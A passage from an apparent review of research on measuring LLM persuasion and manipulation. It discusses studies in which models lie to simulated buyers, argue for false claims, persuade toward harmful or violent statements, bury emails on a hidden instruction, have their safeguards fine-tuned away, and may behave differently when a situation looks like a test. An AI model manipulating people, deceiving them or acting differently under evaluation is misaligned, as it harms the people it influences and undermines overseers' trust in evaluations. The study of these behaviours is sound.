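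They then estimated how strongly two methods would correlate without the noise. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two methods correlate at 0.25 and have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is about 0.29, so noise lowered the observed figure only slightly. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the corrected correlation would be about 0.72, and the two methods might be measuring nearly the same thing.

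For the eight reliable methods, the correction raised the average from 0.25 to 0.29. The researchers used the low end of each reliability estimate, which made the correction as large as was reasonable. The result was still far below 0.7, a common minimum for two measures of the same concept. With only fifteen models, the uncorrected average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.50, and even 0.50 would be at most moderate agreement.

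A reliable judge can still be biased. One that always prefers longer answers, for example, would be very reliable. The researchers therefore repeated some tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different developer, as the target. Two methods ranked the models in a fairly similar order as before (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83). Results were less stable within Reduce Meat, which uses one simulated person who is easy to persuade and one who is hard to persuade. Models that did better with one tended to do worse with the other (correlation of −0.30).

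### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Agreement among the five rational-persuasion methods was 0.56. Agreement among the three reliable manipulation methods was only 0.03, and their agreement with the rational-persuasion methods was 0.06. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two models on four of the five rational-persuasion tasks and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tasks.

Dementaviciute and colleagues call the pattern only indicative, because they had tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods, such as by topic, scorer and length of conversation. The best of so many groupings might look impressive by luck. The pattern is therefore tentative evidence that rational persuasion and manipulation are different abilities.

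They tested this by shuffling the labels. Of the 56 ways to pick three methods out of eight, only 2 did at least as well as the rational–manipulative split, counting the split itself, which gives a p-value of 0.036. But after correction for all eighteen groupings, the p-value was 0.39, meaning that about 39% of random shuffles would make at least one of the eighteen look that good. Eight methods are too few for a clear answer, since even the best possible split would have had an uncorrected p-value of 1 in 56.

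The labels are also open to question. Benign Request counts as rational persuasion because the model could succeed honestly, although the task's instructions offer fifteen manipulative strategies. Classifying it differently reduces the gap between within-group and cross-group agreement from 0.40 to between 0.19 and 0.39. A model could also do well on Subjective Opinion by inventing statistics, because the score depends only on the target's ratings. The labels therefore describe what each task requires, which may differ from the methods a model uses.

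### Unable or unwilling

A model may score badly on a manipulation task because it refused. The researchers scored refusals as zero, which is reasonable for describing the model as the public uses it but can badly distort comparisons of ability.

Suppose models A, B, C and D would rank in that order on both an honest task and a con-artist task if they all tried. If A refuses to play the con artist, it drops to last place on that task and the others each move up one. The ranks on the con-artist task are then 4, 1, 2, 3, so Σ*d*² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The refusal lowers the rank correlation between the two tasks from 1 to 1 − 72/60 = −0.2, although no model's ability has changed.

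Excluding refused or empty attempts raised the average correlation among the eight methods from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the change came from a few cases. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly all of MakeMePay. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also refused nearly all of MakeMePay.

Models can also decline without saying so. In False Claim, the model's task is to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood instead in 64% of its paragraphs. Including explicit refusals, each model declined to write between 12% and 84% of its paragraphs as instructed. Models that declined more often scored lower (correlation −0.81). More capable models declined more often, so the method made less capable models look like better persuaders.

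The researchers then scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 91%, compared with a median of 63%, and False Claim's average agreement with the other reliable methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This is the study's best evidence that differences in models' willingness to support false claims had obscured differences in their ability. But the models chose which paragraphs to write honestly, so if GPT-5.6 Sol supported only the falsehoods that were easiest to defend, 91% overstates its ability.

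A low manipulation score doesn't prove that a model is bad at manipulating people. The score may be low because the model has good safeguards, which are worth having but might be removed. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, and point out that developers can measure ability more directly by testing models before their final safety training, as OpenAI has done.

### Whether a model tries

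Other researchers set out to measure whether models will try to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a simulated target of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for violence. GPT-4o played the target and judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion.

All the models attempted persuasion on the harmless topics, but they differed greatly on the 100 most harmful ones. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost all topics of some kinds, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 30% of the time. GPT-4o attempted it on 59 of the 100 topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates in the five harmful categories fell from between 9% and 39% to 2% or less.

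The judge's decisions matched those of three human labellers 84% of the time, excluding outright refusals, which the researchers considered too easy. The judge was much worse at grading how hard a model tried to persuade, so a yes-or-no decision was the sensible choice.

Kowal and colleagues treat any content that appears intended to change someone's beliefs or actions as a persuasion attempt, so a model that argues honestly for a terrible conclusion counts the same as one that lies for it. Their study therefore measures willingness to help cause harmful outcomes, which is important in itself, but we learn little from it about manipulation as a process.

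The models in that test were also told to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied what models do without such instructions. They simulated 6,000 conversations between five LLMs and an artificial user, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. The study was partly meant to compare ordinary replies with replies from models told to be persuasive. Another LLM then checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

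Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 ordinary chatbot replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the replies and in 82% of those to people who wanted something explained simply. Giving reasons is an appropriate response to a request for an explanation, so the high overall rate is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers also caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

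One of the more worrying categories is "framing", which appeared in about a third of ordinary replies and could mean anything from a helpful summary to a slanted one. Human annotators agreed well when the researchers pooled all the labels (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85) but less well when the researchers weighted every technique equally (0.60). This suggests that the rarer techniques were harder to identify, and the most clearly manipulative ones, such as threats, are likely to be among them.

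When the researchers told models to be persuasive, framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, and encouraging the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. A model that encourages reflection less often is less like a rational persuader, even if all its facts are true. It is also risky to draw conclusions about everyday chatbots from experiments that tell the model to persuade, because the instruction changes which techniques the model uses.

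### An instruction to manipulate

*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) varied a model's instructions in 480 debates between LLMs about the causes of climate change. One model argued that humans are the main cause, argued that natural processes are, or took a neutral position. In half of the debates, it also had an instruction to manipulate and persuade the other model, which had no assigned position. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each played both roles, and both sides rated their opinions throughout the twenty rounds.

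The instruction made no consistent difference. The gap between the two models' opinions widened by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 6 without the instruction and narrowed by 0.21 with it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). A narrower gap also doesn't necessarily mean the persuader succeeded, because on average the persuaders changed their own ratings more than their targets did, by 1.52 points compared with 1.07.

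This is weak evidence that manipulation doesn't work on LLMs, because almost nothing worked, and a test in which honest argument has almost no effect is poorly suited to detecting an extra effect of manipulation. Targets moved 0.26 points away from the human-cause view when the persuader argued for it and 0.52 points away when the persuader argued against it, so the persuader's position made a difference of only about a quarter of a point. As a target, GPT-6 Luna began at 5.91 out of 6 and hardly moved.

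Siahkamari and colleagues also point out that they gave the persuader a goal but no tactic. In the 2025 UK political experiments with people, the instruction that raised persuasion most was to use a particular strategy, information. An instruction to "manipulate" doesn't specify how, and without checking the transcripts nobody can tell whether the two versions argued differently.

### Six settings for one kind of behaviour

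A model might still have a stable tendency to manipulate across many situations. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models for such a tendency across 13,590 scenarios. In one setting, the model sold a product to a simulated buyer, and the researchers counted misleading or false answers. In others, it bargained over tokens, argued for false claims before a jury of LLMs, played a game about sharing resources and rated candidates on a committee.

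The models' manipulation rankings in these five settings had an average correlation of 0.055. The correlation between the debate and sales rankings was −0.54, and the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models don't have a stable propensity to manipulate.

The differences between settings were partly predictable. When the task involved lying about facts, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most, so models misled the buyer more when the product was defective. When the task involved the model's own commitments or actions, as in bargaining, instructions and incentives mattered more. Before adding a sixth setting, in which a hidden instruction encouraged the model to bury certain emails, the researchers correctly predicted that instructions would matter most there. The evidence for the general pattern is modest, since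 a test that allowed for the small number of settings gave a p-value of 0.106.

The conclusion about propensity is probably too strong. With six models, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so individual figures like −0.54 mean little. More importantly, several of the tests aren't clearly measuring manipulation. In the resource game, a model scores highly by contributing little to the common pool, which is selfish but doesn't require influencing anyone. On the committee, the score is the bias in the model's private rating of its favoured candidate, before any discussion. We shouldn't expect selfishness, private bias and lying to customers to go together, in people or in models.

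### Two constructs or two kinds of task

These results could just mean that researchers have built tasks that differ in many ways at once. So far, the evidence fits that explanation better than the idea that rational persuasion and manipulation are separate constructs. If manipulation were a single ability, different tests of it should agree, but agreement among the three reliable tests is 0.03.

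That isn't very surprising, given that philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. MakeMeSay fits the covert-influence account, because the target must not notice what is happening. False Claim fits the trickery account. MakeMePay tells the model to be a con artist, which could involve trickery, pressure or both. If manipulation is a cluster of loosely related features, as Cohen thinks, a model could be good at hiding its aims and bad at applying pressure.

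General capability may also explain much of the agreement among the rational-persuasion methods. The researchers gave all fifteen models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and the results had a correlation of 0.90 with the Subjective Opinion ranking, higher than with any other persuasion method. After the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, the agreement between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01. The gap between agreement within the two groups of methods and agreement across them fell from 0.40 to 0.13. Excluding refusals instead reduced the gap to 0.16. So a good part of the apparent split between the groups comes from capable models doing well on honest tasks and refusing dishonest ones.

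A better test would vary the task and the tactics separately. Researchers could have the same models sell a supplement and campaign for a tram line, once using only accurate reasons and once using specified manipulative tactics, with safeguards removed so that none of them refused. If honest persuasion and manipulation are two abilities, the rankings for honest selling and honest campaigning should be similar, as should the two manipulative rankings, while honest and manipulative selling should differ. If ability depends on the kind of task, honest and manipulative selling should produce similar rankings, and selling should differ from campaigning. If all four rankings matched, even after allowing for general capability, one ability would explain them all. Psychologists call this design a multitrait-multimethod matrix, and none of the studies above used it.

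*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to separating persuasiveness from logical strength within one task. Twenty-two human and LLM-based debaters argued under formal rules that let a program determine the logical winner, and crowd workers made 9,702 judgements of which side was more persuasive. The nine LLM versions took the top places in the crowd's ranking but ranked substantially lower on logic. This is fairly good evidence that sounding persuasive and arguing well are different. It doesn't show that the LLMs were manipulative, because people can make bad arguments in good faith.

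### What a simulated target can say about human reasoning

A test with a simulated target can show that a message changes another model's output. It does not show that the message would affect a person's reasoning in the same way, which is an additional assumption. Kowal and colleagues say that researchers widely dispute whether LLMs adequately model human cognition.

In Benign Request, the simulated target accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist. Its resistance came from a sentence in its prompt rather than from the interests, habits and relationships that lead people to resist. In the climate debates, targets accepted the persuader's latest argument in 90.4% of turns, yet their overall ratings moved little. When researchers inferred a target's opinion from these acceptances and rejections, it matched the target's own rating only about a third of the time. It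 is therefore unclear what counts as the target's opinion, let alone whether anything has bypassed its reasoning.

Pressure is even harder to simulate. The target model in MakeMePay has an imaginary $100 and loses nothing by handing it over. Unlike a person, it won't worry about disappointing a companion or buy something just to end an awkward conversation. A tactic that relies on loneliness or embarrassment might therefore look harmless in a simulation but work very well on people.

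Researchers could check whether simulated targets respond as people do by showing both the same messages, one tactic at a time. If evidence moved both by 10 points, but an anchor price moved people by 6 and the simulated targets by 1, the simulation would be useful for studying evidence but misleading for studying anchors. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that only some automated methods have been checked against people. The results are good for methods that score arguments and mixed for those that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

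Even simulated targets that respond to familiar tactics just as people do might respond differently to new ones. A model trained to persuade them might find a tactic that exploits a quirk of the simulation and has no effect on people, or fail to find one that works only on people.

Simulated conversations are more informative about what the persuader does. If a model invents a clinical trial to persuade a simulated customer, the lie is in the transcript whether or not the customer believes it. Researchers concerned with process harm can therefore use simulations to look for attempted deception or threats on subjects too dangerous for volunteers. They still have to assume that the model would treat a real customer the same way. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much the models in their scenarios changed their behavior because the situation looked like a test.
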